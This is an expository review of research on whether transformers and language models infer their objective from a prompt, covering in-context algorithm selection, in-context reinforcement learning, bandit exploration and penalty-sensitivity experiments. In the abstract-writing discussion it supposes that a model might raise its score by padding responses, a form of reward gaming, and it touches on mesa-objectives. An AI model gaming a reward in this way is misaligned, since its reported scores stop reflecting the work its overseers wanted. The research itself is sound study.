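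### Choosing by held-out examples

Given layers for several losses, a transformer still needs a way to choose. One of the mechanisms that Bai and colleagues constructed works like the validation that statisticians use to compare models. Markers in the input divide the demonstrations into a training part and a held-out part. The network runs several procedures side by side on the training part, and an attention layer computes each procedure's average loss on the held-out part. The following layers compare these scores:

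cₖ = Σ ReLU(Lₖ − Lⱼ)

Here Lₖ is the held-out loss of procedure k, and cₖ is the sum of the amounts by which other procedures beat it. The best procedure has cₖ = 0. The network discards any procedure whose cₖ exceeds a small tolerance and outputs a weighted average of the rest. The comparison takes only three layers.

In the main example, the network chooses the penalty in ridge regression. On the two points x = 1 with y = 2 and x = 2 with y = 4, ridge regression gives a weight of 2 without a penalty and a weight of 1 with a penalty of 5. Suppose the held-out demonstration has x = 3, where these weights predict 6 and 3. If its target is 5.5, the squared errors are 0.25 and 6.25, so the network keeps the weight of 2. If its target is 3.5, the errors are reversed and the network keeps the weight of 1.

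Both candidates here minimize squared error plus a penalty, so only the strength of the penalty depends on the prompt. But the mechanism works for any set of procedures. Bai and colleagues also use it to choose a link function, the curve that turns w·x into a prediction. In their setup, each link function has its own loss. A straight line goes with squared error, and the S-shaped logistic curve goes with logistic loss. A transformer that chooses the link function from the prompt therefore also chooses the form of its inner loss.

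### Testing the labels first

The network can also check the data before fitting anything. Bai and colleagues built a test for whether all the labels are 0 or 1. A label scores 1 if it is exactly 0 or 1 and 0 if it is more than ε from both, and the score falls linearly in between. One attention layer with six heads computes the average score. The network uses logistic regression if the average is 1 and least squares if it is ½ or less.

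Take ε = 0.1 and the demonstrations x = 1 with y = 0 and x = 2 with y = 1. Both labels score 1, so the network minimizes the logistic loss

Σ [log(1 + exp(w·xᵢ)) − yᵢ·w·xᵢ]

The best weight is about 0.42, so at x = 3 the predicted probability that the label is 1 is 1/(1 + exp(−1.26)), or about 0.78. Least squares on the same points would give a weight of 0.4 and a prediction of 1.2, which is too large to be a probability.

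If the second label changes from 1 to 1.2, it scores 0, the average falls to ½, and the network switches to least squares. The weight becomes 2.4/5 = 0.48 and the prediction 1.44. The network has changed its loss because one label changed slightly, without any instruction in the prompt.

### What trained networks do

These constructions show what a transformer's weights could do. To see what training produces, Bai and colleagues trained 12-layer networks on mixtures of tasks with inputs of 20 numbers, then compared each network with standard algorithms and with networks trained on only one task.

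In one experiment, the targets followed a random linear function plus noise, and the amount of noise varied between prompts. The researchers trained the network on noise levels of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, and tested it at 0.1 and 0.5. The best ridge penalties for these two levels are 0.2 and 5, with the penalty defined as in the two-point example. The network came close to the best ridge regression at both. The specialists did well at their own noise level and worse at the other.

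The researchers repeated the experiment with a GPT-2-style network that made a prediction after every demonstration. They trained it on two noise levels, and it nearly matched ridge regression with the better penalty at every prompt length. After 20 demonstrations, it did better across the two levels than ridge regression could with any single penalty.

This shows that the network adapts to the noise in the prompt, but it could do so while minimizing squared error on every prompt, like the model that treats the 9 in the readings 1, 2 and 9 as possibly garbled.

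The experiment on regression and classification comes closer to a change of loss. A single network received prompts with either numerical targets or binary labels, all generated from random linear functions. With 40 demonstrations, it matched least squares on regression and logistic regression on classification. The GPT-2-style network matched them at every prompt length. Networks trained on only one task again did worse on the other.

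Bai and colleagues also trained with a different loss for each kind of prompt, squared error for regression and logistic loss for classification, so training rewarded the network for treating the two differently. The form of the labels always showed which loss applied.

Two things limit what we can conclude about the network's inner loss. On classification, the researchers measured only how often the predicted label was right, and procedures with different losses can choose the same labels. Squared error and the logistic loss also have the same best prediction. If a label is 1 with probability 0.7, predicting 0.7 minimizes both. They differ in how they penalize errors, and logistic regression also assumes a curve that suits probabilities. The experiment doesn't test a switch that would change the target itself, such as from the mean to the median.

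Training also doesn't always produce an algorithm that a construction shows is possible. Bai and colleagues proved that transformers can implement the Lasso, a version of linear regression that favors weight vectors with many zeros. The network they trained on such problems beat least squares but did not match the best Lasso. Even to beat least squares, it needed an extra training loss that pushed its second-to-last layer toward the true weights. The researchers did not look for either selection mechanism inside their trained networks, and they list the internal workings as a question for future research.

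### Choosing or averaging

Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, argue that these results don't require selecting an algorithm. They trained transformers on mixtures of function classes, such as linear functions and decision trees, with each prompt drawn from one class. A Bayesian predictor averages over these classes just as it does over tasks, weighting each class i by its probability βᵢ given the prompt. As the number of demonstrations grows, the weight gradually concentrates on the right class, without a separate step to identify it.

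To test this, Panwar and colleagues mixed two classes of linear functions, for which they could compute the exact Bayesian predictor. Each function had ten weights. The first was always 3 in one class and −3 in the other, and the remaining nine were random. The trained network's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian average. The researchers also recovered the network's implicit weights by collecting its predictions on 20 inputs and solving for the weights. These matched the Bayesian average's weights at every prompt length.

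Averaging and choosing can give different predictions after a single demonstration. Suppose the first input number is 1, the squares of the other nine add up to 9, and the target is 3. For this input, targets in the first class have mean 3 and variance 9, and targets in the second have mean −3 and the same variance. The target is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely under the first class, so β₁ is 0.88. For a test input of 1 followed by nine zeros, the right answer is either 3 or −3. A network that picked the more likely class would predict 3, but the average is 0.88 × 3 − 0.12 × 3, or about 2.3.

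This is good evidence that that network does not make a hard choice. It is weaker evidence against separate components, because the Bayesian average describes only the output. A network could compute a prediction for each class in one set of heads and the β's in another. The selection mechanism that Bai and colleagues constructed also averages candidates when their held-out scores are close. They point out that the exact Bayesian predictor for mixed noise levels is a weighted mixture of ridge regressions.

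The prediction of 2.3 also reflects the loss. A weighted average of 3 and −3 minimizes expected squared error, whereas the median, 3, would minimize expected absolute error. Panwar and colleagues trained all of their regression networks with squared error, so their mixtures varied the kind of function but never the loss.

Their experiments with functions built from waves of different frequencies also bear on how a learner chooses among functions that fit the same few demonstrations equally well, which is another part of the objective. The network preferred functions with low frequencies when those frequencies were more common in training, but showed no preference when all frequencies were equally common. So the preference came from the training data rather than from a general bias toward simple functions.

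### When the task changes midway

If a network infers from its prompt which kind of function applies, switching to another kind partway through the prompt should show how strongly that inference persists. In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on linear functions of two numbers and on quadratic functions, which use the squares of those numbers. Each training prompt contained only one function. At test time, they gave the transformers up to 20 examples of one kind followed by up to 20 of the other, then tested predictions for the second kind.

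More linear examples before the switch led to larger errors on the quadratic function. More quadratic examples after the switch reduced the errors, though each further example helped less. The same pattern appeared when the quadratic examples came first.

Recovery also depended on the order of training. Networks trained first on linear functions and then only on quadratic ones recovered fastest after a switch to quadratic functions. They did much worse after a switch to linear functions, apparently because they had partly forgotten those. Networks trained on a random mixture from the start recovered least. Networks trained on linear functions first and then on a mixture fell in between.

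Rød and colleagues interpret the network as a learned optimizer whose training data suddenly change. But a learner with a fixed loss that fitted all the examples together would also show interference, as would a Bayesian learner that assumes one function per prompt. The researchers leave a comparison with standard regression methods to future work, so we don't know whether the networks showed more interference than least squares would on the same examples. They also caution against drawing quantitative conclusions about large language models from such small networks.

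The function changes partway through these prompts, but the researchers score every prediction by squared error. The experiment therefore tests how readily a network revises its estimate of the task, not whether it can change its loss.

### A fixed menu and a fixed score

In the constructions by Bai and colleagues, the prompt does determine which loss the network lowers, as a defender of the inferred-objective account can point out. If the network lowered only squared error, it would predict 1.2 in the example with labels 0 and 1, but it predicts 0.78. The constructions are working examples of the kind of circuit imagined in the forum post, which switches among hard-coded losses.

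The menu is a serious restriction, though. Each additional loss needs its own heads, and the layers that compare held-out scores grow roughly with the square of the number of candidates. With 10 candidates, their feed-forward networks need up to 111 units. The network also can't use a loss that isn't on its menu, even one that an engineer could add by changing a single constant. It is easier to retarget than a layer with one loss, but much harder than a general optimizer.

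A defender of the fixed-objective account can reply that the real objective is the held-out score, whose form the weights fix. Suppose a prompt contains the readings 1, 2 and 9 twice, once in the training part and once in the held-out part. One procedure minimizes squared error and guesses the mean, 4, and another minimizes absolute error and guesses the median, 2. Both procedures are available to the network, but it keeps the 4 if it scores the guesses by squared error on the held-out readings, and the 2 if it scores them by absolute error.

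This reply is more than a redescription, because it specifies the loss in advance and predicts an answer. It works less well for the label test, which doesn't score anything, and where the network applies a rule that links a feature of the data to a procedure. Someone who favors the task-inference account could say that the network recognizes a kind of task and applies a mapping learned for it, even though that mapping involves optimization.

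Neither mechanism passes the test that follows from nostalgebraist's objection, in which two prompts contain the same data but require different objectives. In both mechanisms, the loss depends only on the demonstrations, so a user who wanted a least-squares fit to labels of 0 and 1 would still get logistic regression. The networks in Panwar et al. and Rød et al. also had to infer the task from the examples alone, and Zhang and Cao used a single loss.

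Extending the constructions to pass would be easy. An additional token could hold a 0 or a 1, and the network could read it instead of the label test's result. The network would then use squared error in one prompt and logistic loss in another, even with the same demonstrations. A transformer can therefore change its loss to suit the prompt, at least among losses it already implements. It is much less clear whether training on ordinary text gives a language model several losses to choose from, or a cue for choosing among them that is independent of the data.

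## Do language models optimize a score given in the prompt?

A prompt can contain a model's own earlier attempts at a task, each with a score, instead of demonstrations with correct answers. Demonstrations show what a right answer looks like, so a model can do well by continuing the pattern. Scores only rank the attempts, so if all of them are poor, the model has to work out from the scores what would be better. Scores are therefore a better test of whether a prompt can supply an objective.

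Researchers call this in-context reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a network's weights so that its actions earn higher rewards, which are numbers that rate the actions. The in-context version keeps the weights fixed and puts the rewards in the prompt.

Improvement alone doesn't show that the model is optimizing the reward. Suppose a model chooses the setting of a dial and has received rewards of 10, 20 and 30 for settings 1, 2 and 3. Its next choice depends on how it uses these results.

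| What the model does | Rewards 10, 20, 30 | Rewards reversed | Rewards removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches for a higher reward | 4 or more | 0 or less | No preference |
| Copies the attempt with the highest reward | 3 | 1 | No preference |
| Copies attempts regardless of reward | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 | 1, 2 or 3 |
| Ignores the record and samples again | Same as at first | Same as at first | Same as at first |

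Removing or reversing the rewards shows whether a model uses them at all, but it doesn't show whether the model is searching or just copying the best attempt. To show that it is searching, the model has to produce something better than anything in its prompt. Comparing it with a model that makes the same number of attempts without seeing the earlier ones rules out the possibility that the improvement comes only from resampling.

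### Models trained to raise rewards in context

Some networks learn in context from rewards because researchers trained them to. An early example is RL², which Duan and colleagues introduced in 2016. Its memory lets it adapt to a new task while its weights stay fixed.

Algorithm Distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a transformer on records of a reinforcement learning algorithm improving at many tasks. The transformer learns to predict the algorithm's next action from the preceding history. Since the recorded actions get better over time, the actions it predicts must also get better to match them. The trained network also improved on new bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options (called arms) whose average rewards are unknown. The best arms in these problems were the opposite of those in training, so the network can't simply have memorized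 which arms to choose.

The prompt therefore determines which actions are good, but the ranking of high rewards above low ones comes from training. The training loss measured only how well the transformer predicted actions, so the transformer learned to imitate the algorithm's process of improvement. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* that such a transformer can also inherit the algorithm's poor behavior.

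Their own method trains a transformer to estimate how much reward each action will eventually bring. The tasks share the same states and actions but differ in their rewards or in how actions change the state. One part of the network compresses recent experience into a description of the task, and the estimates depend on that description. To estimate the value V of a state, the training loss uses squared error but counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates. If the possible actions are worth 1, 2 and 9, and underestimates count nine times as much, the best V is

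(0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 9) / (0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9) ≈ 7.6

Ordinary squared error would give the mean, 4. The network then learns to imitate recorded actions, weighting each by exp((Q − V)/λ), where Q is the action's estimated value and λ is a constant. With λ = 1, the action worth 9 counts about 1,100 times as much as the action worth 2. At test time, a new prompt can change the network's estimates of which actions are valuable, but its preference for valuable actions comes from training. The objective is therefore fixed and the prompt supplies the data, much as in the regression networks, where the objective is squared error.

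### Scored attempts in pretrained language models

General-purpose language models are harder to explain because they learn mostly from ordinary text, not from histories like these. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) argues that these models can still do reinforcement learning in context.

Their program gives the model a task and scores its response. It then repeats the task with all earlier responses in the prompt, each followed by the word "Reward" and a number. It also instructs the model to write either a response completely different from the earlier ones or one that earns a higher reward. In one version the program alternates between these two instructions, and in another the model chooses between them.

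One of the tasks is the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers into 24 using basic arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved the problems and scored each step from 0 to 3, according to how likely the remaining numbers were to reach 24. In one attempt with 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model computed 9 + 10 = 19, then 19 − 13 = 6, then 6 + 4 = 10, and scored these steps 3, 3 and 0. A model that keeps the first two steps can reach 24 by changing the last to 6 × 4.

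Other tasks included science experiments in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation, and problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition for high school students. The table compares the method with independent attempts and with two methods that use written feedback. In Self-Refine, the model criticizes its own responses, while in Reflexion it sees the rewards and writes reflections on its responses.

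| Task | Scored attempts | Self-Refine | Reflexion | Independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 (% solved) | 90 | 47 | 44 | 49 |
| ScienceWorld (out of 100) | 88 | 83 | 74 | 75 |
| HMMT, Qwen3-32B (% solved) | 33 | 17 | 23 | – |
| Writing unseen abstracts (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

The first two rows use each method's best result on each problem. On the Game of 24, the scored and independent methods each had about 50 attempts, and the researchers even used the true answers to pick the best independent attempt. The scored method also did well at writing coherent passages around four given sentences. An automated judge preferred its passages to Reflexion's 59% of the time and to the best independent attempt's 94% of the time. But when Qwen3-32B used its reasoning mode on AIME, another mathematics competition, Self-Refine solved 83% of problems and the scored method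 solved 80%.

These comparisons rule out plain resampling as the whole explanation, at least for the Game of 24. To test what the rewards contribute, Song and colleagues set them all to zero in one experiment, and in another they removed the rewards and always asked for something different. Performance dropped both times. It also dropped when the prompt kept only the three latest attempts, but not when the program always asked for a higher reward instead of alternating. Song and colleagues also plotted a version without any added instruction but did not discuss it.

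The drops suggest that the model uses the rewards, but the experiments changed other things too. A zero on every attempt still gives the model information, because it marks them all as failures. Always asking for something different also prevents the model from improving a good attempt. These experiments don't show that the model searches for what earns a high reward, because a model that copied its highest-scoring attempts would also get worse without the rewards.

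The abstract-writing task is better evidence of searching. GPT-4.1 mini received only the titles of 30 papers published after its training data ended and had to write their abstracts. The reward measured how much of the real abstract's wording appeared in the response. Over 200 rounds the score rose to 0.59, while the best of 1,024 independent attempts reached 0.44. Copying one earlier attempt unchanged could not have produced this gain, though combining pieces of several good attempts might have. Longer responses could also have raised the score, because the measure doesn't penalize extra words. If the model made its responses longer because longer ones had scored well, it was optimizing the reward, but not in the way the researchers intended.

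The team also randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10 to earlier responses and measured how much each attention head in Qwen3-32B attended to each response. Attention correlated with the reward in 597 of 2,048 heads, compared with about 102 expected by chance. Of those 597 heads, 249 attended more to highly rewarded responses and 348 to poorly rewarded ones. The model therefore distinguishes high rewards from low ones, but the measurement doesn't show how it uses the difference.

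Song and colleagues' overall argument, which they call a "duck test," is that the process is probably reinforcement learning because it behaves like reinforcement learning. This is evidence for what Hubinger and colleagues call a behavioral objective, but not for a mesa-objective inside the network.

### Wrong rewards

A more direct test is to give the model wrong rewards. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* with Qwen-3.5-9B, a model with 9 billion weights, on two collections of programming problems and on ScienceWorld. The model again saw its own earlier attempts, with true rewards, reversed rewards, random rewards or no rewards.

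The model improved in all four conditions and did clearly better than with independent attempts. Reversed rewards made it only slightly worse on the programming problems. Random and missing rewards gave about the same final scores as true ones, although there could still be modest differences. For example, on one set of programming problems, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of true rewards over none ran from −6 to 13 percentage points.

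As the model improved, it changed which attempts appeared in its later prompts. To remove this complication, Kwon and colleagues gave six models a fixed set of five attempts per programming problem and changed only the rewards. In 213 of 360 combinations of model and problem, showing attempts with true rewards did not improve results over independent attempts. In another 133, it helped, but true rewards did no better than random rewards, reversed rewards, or both. True rewards were better than both in only 14 combinations. Ties counted against the true rewards, which matters when several conditions solve the same problem perfectly.

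The researchers then measured how often the model repeated an earlier program. When the prompt contained no earlier programs, 16.3% of the model's answers happened to match one of ten stored attempts. When the prompt included the attempts but no rewards, 34.3% matched. Adding true rewards raised repetition of the best attempt from 1.8% to 3.0% of answers and lowered repetition of the worst from 3.1% to 2.5%. Moving the best attempt to the end of the prompt raised its repetition much more, to 13.2%. An instruction to try a different direction hardly reduced repetition.

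Rewards changed the probabilities in the direction that reinforcement learning would predict. Showing the worst attempt without a reward raised its average log probability per token by 0.416. The increase was 0.360 with its true low reward and 0.474 with a false high reward. Kwon and colleagues report the effect of rewards as 14% of the effect of showing the attempt, because they compare the false reward with no reward. Comparing the false reward with the true one gives a difference of 0.114, or 27%, which is still small relative to the effect of showing the attempt.

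Shuffling the middle lines of the attempted programs or inserting tokens that broke them hardly changed the results, but replacing them with attempts at a different problem roughly halved the score on one of the programming collections. This resembles Min and colleagues' finding that random labels do little harm if the inputs, labels and format are appropriate. Kwon and colleagues conclude that their models mostly imitate and do not do reinforcement learning.

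Their conclusion may not apply to all models or prompts, because they did not test very large models and their prompts asked for code or a single action without an explanation. When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought first, it distinguished between the best and worst attempts much more than it did without one, repeating the best in 5.7% of answers and the worst in 1.3%. However, in the test with fixed attempts, two GPT-5 models that could reason before answering were no more sensitive to rewards than the other models. Wording also mattered on ScienceWorld, where reversing the rewards did more harm when they were words from "failure" to "success" than when they were numbers.

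### Learning from right and wrong

Verbal feedback had a larger effect in *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024). The models classified short texts, such as customers' questions to a bank, into as many as 150 categories. After each answer, the model received feedback on whether it was right or wrong, but not the correct category. Later prompts contained a random tenth of the earlier questions, with the model's answers and the feedback. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's final accuracy.

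| Feedback in the prompt | Bank questions, 77 categories (%) | General requests, 150 categories (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier answers (start) | 17.2 | 24.6 |
| Right answers only | 66.0 | 81.4 |
| Right and wrong answers | 45.8 | 58.2 |
| Right and wrong answers, feedback reversed | 28.2 | 44.8 |
| All answers, no feedback | 30.8 | 38.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 21.4 | 20.8 |

The model did clearly better with true feedback than with reversed or missing feedback, so it used the true feedback. With reversed feedback, its accuracy still rose, to about the level it reached with no feedback. A model that fully followed the reversed feedback would have avoided correct answers and fallen below its starting accuracy. Much as language models do with flipped labels, it partly followed the prompt while keeping to the usual meanings of the category names.

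The model learned most when the program removed every wrong answer from the prompt. The model can imitate the remaining correct demonstrations without comparing rewards. Monea and colleagues stress that, unlike in ordinary in-context learning, the model still has to find the correct answers itself. That is true of the whole process, but it doesn't require the model to optimize anything when it reads the prompt.

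Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. If the learner used the feedback correctly, we would expect wrong answers to help slightly, since each rules out only one of 77 categories. We would expect such a large drop from a learner that partly imitates every answer it sees.

In another experiment, the researchers replaced the category names with meaningless labels. Llama's accuracy on the 150 categories rose from 0.8% to 27.6% when the prompt contained only rewarded answers. Without feedback, the models did not improve. They had to learn what each label meant from the feedback, but they could have done so by imitating the rewarded answers.

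This may explain much of the disagreement with Kwon and colleagues, because how much a reward matters depends on what the model could do without it. A model that already knows roughly how to write a program can benefit from seeing attempts at it even when the rewards are wrong, but attempts with wrong rewards can't help a model learn an arbitrary label.

Reversed scores can also do damage when a model turns them into written advice. *Prompt reinforcing for long-term planning of large language models* (2025) tested a system that repeatedly improves a prompt using feedback written by a language model. The paper reports that reversing 60% of the outside evaluations, which makes the score misleading on average, weakened the improvement. The system evidently used the score, but it did so through written feedback and several runs of the model.

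### Failures to explore

To get a high reward, a model has to try options whose rewards it doesn't know. Language models often try too few. *When Do We Need LLMs?* (2026) describes 2025 research that traced this to two biases, one toward the option with the best rewards so far and one toward options that appear often in the prompt. We would expect the second bias from imitation. Krishnamurthy and colleagues reported similar failures on simple bandit problems in 2024. According to Monea and colleagues, only one prompting strategy succeeded in that work, and it would not carry over to more complex problems.

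The names of the options can affect a model's choices more than their rewards do. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models bandit problems with three arms, which always gave rewards of 75, 50 and 25. They measured regret, the reward a model lost by not always choosing the best arm, scaled from 0 (always choosing the best arm) to 1 (always choosing the worst).

When the arms had random strings as names, Qwen3-32B had a regret of 0.16, about the same as a standard bandit algorithm's 0.15. When the worst arm was named "Highest" and the best was named "Lowest", its regret rose to 0.79. In a version about recommending clothes, OLMo 3.1 32B had a regret of 1.00, which means it chose the worst option every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite mostly resisted misleading names, but not when they drew on knowledge about clothes. The researchers ran each condition only ten times,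 so small differences mean little.

OLMo never tried the arm with a reward of 75, so its failure doesn't show that it preferred a reward of 25. It relied on its expectations about the names instead of searching the arms.

The models also explored more when rewards were negative. Austin and colleagues subtracted 100 from each reward, changing 75, 50 and 25 to −25, −50 and −75, which left the best arm and the differences between rewards unchanged. A standard bandit algorithm given the reward scale would behave the same in both cases. But for a model that isn't given the scale, a negative reward may be reasonable evidence that better options exist. Either way, the model's response to the number depends on what it learned about rewards in training.

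### When the objective is not stated

In all of these experiments, the model is told in some way what counts as success. By contrast, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which an agent enters an unfamiliar game without instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and what counts as winning.

In July 2026, *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 13.3% on the benchmark's 25 public games by itself and 85.1% inside software that let it store notes, write a program simulating the game and check its predictions. So a 2026 model can do well without being told the goal, though most of the success depended on the surrounding software. The score doesn't separate working out the goal from working out the controls.

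That software also makes it harder to say where any optimization takes place. Suppose a model only copies its best attempt with small random changes. If its best dial setting so far is 3, it might try 2.7 and then 3.3. If 3.3 earns more, the model copies that next, and over many rounds the setting climbs. The loop searches for a high reward, although each forward pass only imitates. Song and colleagues' results could come from a loop like this, so they don't show that a forward pass lowers a loss, whether that loss is fixed or inferred from the prompt.

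Even if a forward pass did search for a higher reward, its objective might still be fixed, because training could have taught the model to maximize whatever the prompt calls a reward. Unlike a higher-level objective proposed only after seeing the answer, this one predicts in advance that the model will try to increase any number with that name. Song and colleagues always used the word "Reward", and their instruction to improve asked for more of it. The prompt therefore specified that higher was better, and the model had to discover only what earned a high reward.

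## Which experiments could tell the accounts apart?

To tell the accounts apart, an experiment needs a prompt for which a fixed loss, an inferred objective and a stored mapping lead to different answers. The table gives each account's predictions for four such tests. The predictions for the fixed-objective account are based on the assumption that the loss is squared error on the data in the prompt.

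| Test | Fixed objective | Inferred objective | Task inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the data and change the stated penalty | The answer stays the same | The answer moves to the new optimum, even for unusual penalties | The answer moves only for penalties with a familiar solution |
| Give demonstrations that fit two rules | Only the data affect which rule the model adopts | Hints about the purpose decide which rule it adopts | It adopts the rule more common in training, unless the wording points to the other |
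| Ask for a new kind of output | The model still judges by squared error | The criterion carries over | The criterion doesn't carry over |
| Swap an internal representation of the objective | There is nothing to swap | Later computation serves the new objective | The swap changes which mapping the model applies |

If the fixed loss is the language-model loss, the stated penalty may change the answer too. Researchers would therefore also have to fine-tune a copy of the model on the prompt and check whether its answer changes in the same way.

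### Changing only the penalty

Suppose a prompt says that an outcome is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100 and asks for a single guess. Each unit of overshooting (guessing too high) costs 3, and each unit of undershooting costs 1. Raising a guess g slightly costs 3 per unit if the outcome is below g, which has probability g/100, and saves 1 per unit otherwise. At the best guess, the two balance:

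3 · g/100 = 1 − g/100, so g = 25

With the costs reversed, the best guess is 75. Under squared error, the best guess is the mean, 50, whatever the prompt says about costs. *Statistical and Economic Evaluation of Time Series Models for Forecasting Arrivals* (2018) gives the general rule that if penalties grow in proportion to the miss, but at different rates for guesses that are too high and too low, the best forecast is a quantile, a value that the outcome falls below with a given probability. With the original costs, that probability is 1/(1 + 3), or 25%.

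A model could answer 25 and 75 without optimizing anything, because this is the newsvendor problem, which business schools teach. It asks how many newspapers to order if unsold copies are worthless, and the solution is a one-line formula that a model may have memorized.

An unusual penalty would make recall much less likely to work. One proposal is to penalize overshooting by the square of the miss and undershooting by 5 per unit. The best guess g then satisfies g² = 5·(100 − g), which gives 20, and swapping the penalties makes it 80. A model that searches for the best guess should do about as well here as in the textbook case. The prompt should ask for the number alone, because a model that writes out the calculus does its optimizing in the text, over many forward passes.

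The nearest existing experiment is in *Large Language Newsvendor* (Liu, Chen and Zhong, 2025). A product sells for 12 francs, and demand is spread evenly from 1 to 300. If the product costs 3 francs, an unsold unit loses 3 and a missed sale loses 9, so the best order is 225. If it costs 9 francs, the best order is 75. The researchers ran ten repetitions of 15 rounds and compared the average orders with those of people in an earlier experiment. The last column gives the change in average order between the two costs as a share of the ideal change, 150.

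| | Average order at cost 3 (best: 225) | Average order at cost 9 (best: 75) | Share of the ideal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 182 | 175 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 169 | 5% |
| LLaMA-8B | 148 | 158 | −7% |
| People | 177 | 134 | 29% |

The models hardly responded to the cost, but the design may have hidden part of their response. They received feedback after every round and tended to adjust their orders toward the latest demand. Each repetition also included both costs, so the first could influence orders under the second. When the distribution of demand was skewed, GPT-4o ordered 166 and 139, close to the best orders of 165 and 135.

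When the prompt included the formula and demand was between 901 and 1,200, GPT-4o's average orders were 1,126 and 976, almost the same as the best orders of 1,125 and 975. So it could apply a procedure that it usually failed to derive from the goal of maximizing profit. This fits the task-inference account, although a formula would help any model.

Other models respond more. *AIM-Bench* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2025) used a scale on which 0 means a model moves all the way from mean demand to the best order, and 1 means it doesn't move at all. For a high-margin product, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no pull toward the mean. GPT-4.1 scored 0.41, GPT-4o scored 0.93 and 1 in two versions of the task, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 1.38, which means it moved the wrong way. A prompt that encouraged reflection lowered Qwen-2.5-72B's score from 0.70 to 0.26. But a model that always orders a lot would also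 score well on a high-margin product, so the models also need to be tested on a matching low-margin product.

### Penalties for wrong answers

More studies have varied the penalty for answering a factual question wrongly when the model may abstain. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and abstaining earns nothing. A model should then answer only if its probability of being right is at least λ/(1 + λ). This threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 99% for a penalty of 100.

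In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied the penalty from 0.1 to 100 for models including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini. The models kept answering almost every question, yet their stated confidence was useful. When the researchers applied the threshold to that confidence themselves, instead of leaving the decision to the model, GPT-5-nano's average score on a very hard set of questions, adjusted for the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero.

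*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) separated the effects of the penalty and the wording. The prompt told 12 versions of small open models to answer only if their probability of being right exceeded a threshold. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention had little room to rise by then, but raising the threshold didn't increase it without the line either. An experimenter who compared only prompts with and without the rule could easily have mistaken the effect of the wording for obedience to a new objective. Larger models may do better, since Moon cites earlier work in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, though still too little.

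If a model's behavior barely changes when the scoring rule does, that doesn't prove its objective is fixed. The model may understand the rule but fail to combine it with the rest of the task. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) included a case in which a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. Models refused only 6 to 42% of difficult science questions in this case. With bare gambles in place of the questions, they refused 93 to 99% of the time. Splitting the task into separate prompts for answering, estimating confidence and weighing the stakes also helped. With a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.5 to −1.3. Listing the same three steps in a single prompt hardly helped.

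Moon also trained a 7-billion-weight model to follow thresholds, which bears on whether a model has one adjustable procedure or a separate branch for each objective. After training at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9, the model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, where it should have answered more. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should: 64% at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, which was not among the four. But at new thresholds, its decisions never matched the intended rule better than they matched the rule for a neighboring training threshold. This looks more like blending learned cases than applying a criterion, but it is one training run on one model.

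### Learning from numbers under different penalties

None of these experiments requires the model to learn from demonstrations. A better test would put data in the prompt and change the penalty for errors in the prediction, which is feasible because language models can be good numerical predictors. Vacareanu, Negru and colleagues (2024), in *From Words to Numbers*, gave models 50 demonstrations of a linear function with three inputs, only one of which mattered, and asked for the next output with no explanation. These were the average absolute errors:

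| Method | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.12 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.14 |
| GPT-4 | 2.26 |
| Gradient boosting | 2.58 |
| Random forest | 5.32 |

Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, used noisy points from random curves to compare Qwen3 models with Gaussian-process regression, a Bayesian method that starts from prior assumptions about the curves, including how smooth they are. The models' errors approached those of Gaussian-process regression as the number of demonstrations grew to 49, and they stayed well below the error expected from copying the value at the nearest known point.

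Neither experiment can show which loss the models use. The linear targets had no noise, so the true function minimizes every loss. In the experiment with curves, the noise was symmetric, so squared and absolute error have the same best prediction.

One possible experiment would use skewed noise, so that the best prediction depends on the loss. Suppose the target is 2x in four out of five demonstrations, chosen at random, and 2x + 10 in the others. For x = 3, the best prediction is 8 under squared error, 6 under absolute error, and 16 if undershooting is penalized nine times as heavily as overshooting. Researchers could give a model the same 50 demonstrations with each of the three losses.

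If changing only the penalty moved the prediction to 16, squared error could not be the model's whole objective. It would count against task inference if the model did as well with unfamiliar penalties as with familiar ones. A prediction of 8 under every penalty would count against the inferred-objective account, provided the same model could find the best guess when the prompt stated the probabilities.

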